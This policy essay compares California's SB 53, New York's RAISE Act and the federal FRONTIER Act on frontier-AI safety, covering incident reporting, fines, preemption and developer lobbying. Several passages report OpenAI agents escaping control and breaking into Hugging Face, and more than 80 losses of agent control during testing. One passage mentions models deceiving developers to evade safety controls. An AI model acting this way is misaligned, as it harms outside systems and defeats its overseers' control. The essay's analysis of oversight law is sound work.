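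SB 53's incident-reporting rules may also miss some of the most worrying incidents. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents injured no one when they broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in did not meet that test. It might still count under another part of the definition, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its safety controls. The FRONTIER Act would cover any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone was hurt.

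California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began a formal investigation of the attack in August. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November. Both of his claims rest on laws older than SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance. Nobody appears to have reported a penalty under SB 53 by early December.

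According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, or only about $200,000 if each case counted once. A court order to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which he also wants, would matter far more. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the claims.

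Bonta may have chosen these general laws because they can apply to conduct that a developer's framework does not cover. A new AI statute should therefore leave them in place, as the FRONTIER Act would.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

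The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred, compared with California's usual 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish yearly reports. If the state hires people who understand frontier models, this office may matter more than the shorter deadline, because SB 53 doesn't make any official responsible for judging frameworks.

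Since the Act doesn't take effect until January 2027, nobody knows yet how well it works.

### The federal bills after the November elections

The FRONTIER Act would put heavier duties on bigger developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers, with revenue and spending measured over the previous three years.

| Tier | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
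| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Report on new models; report critical incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; register; have a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Keep an IVO that assesses whether its safeguards are good enough |

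An IVO could conclude that a developer's framework was too weak even if the developer followed it fully, whereas Illinois's auditors only have to check compliance. But the bill treats safeguards as good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest assessors could easily disagree about that, and a developer that expected its model to cure several diseases could use those benefits to justify a very large risk.

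The bill's fines are much larger than California's. A developer could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long breach could cost up to $30 million, compared with up to $1 million in California. Violating an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce could bring fines of up to $10 million a day. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary would need a fresh finding to renew it. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

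These limits make political misuse harder, but they also narrow the power. The Secretary would have to find an impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could still release a model it had tested badly unless the Secretary found such a risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, also complains that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*).

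A Senate draft might go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that senators were considering a duty of care for developers and a power to block the release of unsafe models. A company could challenge a decision in federal court. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who would run the tests.

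Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. From January they will have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 259 of the 435 representatives, according to Lau and colleagues. This makes a law more likely, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need votes from at least four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed a bill, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him.

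An Annenberg survey cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) found that 53 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But the White House's March 2026 legislative framework opposed creating a new federal body to make rules for AI (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would be hard to reconcile with that position.

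In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined bill could be ready for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But at the start of December, Trahan was still rewriting the bill and considering going ahead without him. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapses, and its supporters must introduce it again.

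### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Preemption is when a national law displaces state laws. States can keep stricter laws if the national law is a floor, but not if it is a ceiling. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would set a ceiling on new state duties in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office wrote that it was aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan released a revised outline, but not the full text. The outline would turn the ceiling into a floor.

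Supporters of a ceiling want a single rulebook. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which were enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general. Very few of the 131 laws are likely to concern frontier safety, so the FRONTIER Act would probably bring a much smaller benefit.

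The cost of complying with different state laws also depends on how they differ. If California allows 15 days to report an incident and New York allows three, a developer can satisfy both by reporting within three days. Complying would cost more if each state required a different kind of audit. Supporters of a federal ceiling could fairly object that following the strictest law lets one state make policy for the whole country.

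The main argument for a floor is that Congress might pass a weak law and then not update it for years. Brad Carson, who leads ARI, warned that the June draft's three-year freeze would stop states from responding to new dangers (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In a letter that month, 203 state legislators from 42 states also opposed the freeze. States have often acted first on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

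One difficulty with a federal floor is deciding which state laws are stricter. A state might require more frequent audits but let the developer choose the auditor, and lawyers could argue about whether that protected people better than the federal law did. *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) raises the question of who would decide. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by making the federal form and deadline for incident reports the only ones, while letting states add substantive safety duties. Developers would then file one report, and states could still act if the federal rules were inadequate.

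### Why some developers ask for binding rules

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for federal regulation in September. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 a year earlier. It said it preferred federal rules, but AI development wouldn't wait for Washington to agree on them, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

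A developer can have good reasons to want a law. If it already pays for careful testing, a law makes its rivals pay for it too, which eases the prisoner's dilemma that weakens voluntary pledges. A law can also clarify what courts and regulators expect of a company. And some of the people who run these companies seem sincerely worried about what they are building.

Some critics suspect that large developers want regulation that keeps out smaller companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but 20 per cent for a rival that brings in $100 million. This is a reasonable worry about AI regulation in general, but it applies less to SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, which reserve their heaviest duties for the biggest developers.

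More plausibly, developers support a weak law to prevent a strong one. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that California weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied against it. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the June draft in Congress, which would have frozen state laws on AI development. Groups including Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, criticised the freeze.

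Segerson and Miceli's model may also explain the timing. When legislation is unlikely, a company saves money by opposing it. Once a law looks likely, the company may gain more by helping to write it. OpenAI's requests in 2026 fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that the Hugging Face attack changed the company's mind.

Legislators can judge a company's proposal without knowing its motives. It is more useful to ask whether the proposal would require anything the company doesn't already do, and whether the company still supports the bill after legislators add an outside inspector or remove a limit on how strict state laws can be. Anthropic and OpenAI's support for Illinois's compulsory audits counts in their favour, because the audits will require more of them than SB 53 does.

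### Signs that a choice is failing

A government should decide in advance what would show that its choice isn't working, since its officials will later have reasons to defend it.

| Problem | What outsiders could see | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Companies adopt a practice without changing their conduct | More companies sign, but none can name a release that it delayed or changed as a result | Replace the general promise with a measurable duty and a date, and publish each company's results |
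| Repeated delay | The government or a standards body postpones the same deadline twice | Start the parts that are ready, and apply a simple default rule until the rest arrives |
| Outdated rules | Every new model passes the required test, or models below the threshold match those above it | Keep the duty, but let an expert body revise the test and the threshold |
| Paper compliance | Audits find almost nothing wrong while serious incidents continue | Repeat a random sample of the tests, and examine the models as well as the documents |
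| A regulator without staff | Reports go unanswered, posts stay vacant, or officials have never rejected a framework | Charge developers fees to pay for staff, and concentrate on the largest developers first |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. Every model might pass a test because every developer has become more careful, and a regulator might impose no fines because nobody has broken the law. An independent check can usually show whether the innocent explanation is correct, as the repeat measurements of factory pollution in Gujarat did.

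A delay can be justified, and the one proposed for the US braking rule may be. A regulator that asks for more time should publish its new evidence and say what it would need to see to meet the next deadline. If it asks again without new evidence, the legislature should stop treating the problem as a technical one.

A staff shortage is the easiest problem to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six developers each release six models a year, and that checking a release properly takes two specialists six weeks. The regulator needs 36 × 12 = 432 weeks of specialist work a year, or about ten specialists if each works 44 weeks. With three, it could check 11 of the 36 releases. A legislature can do this calculation before it passes the law, and either pay for ten specialists or require checks on fewer models.
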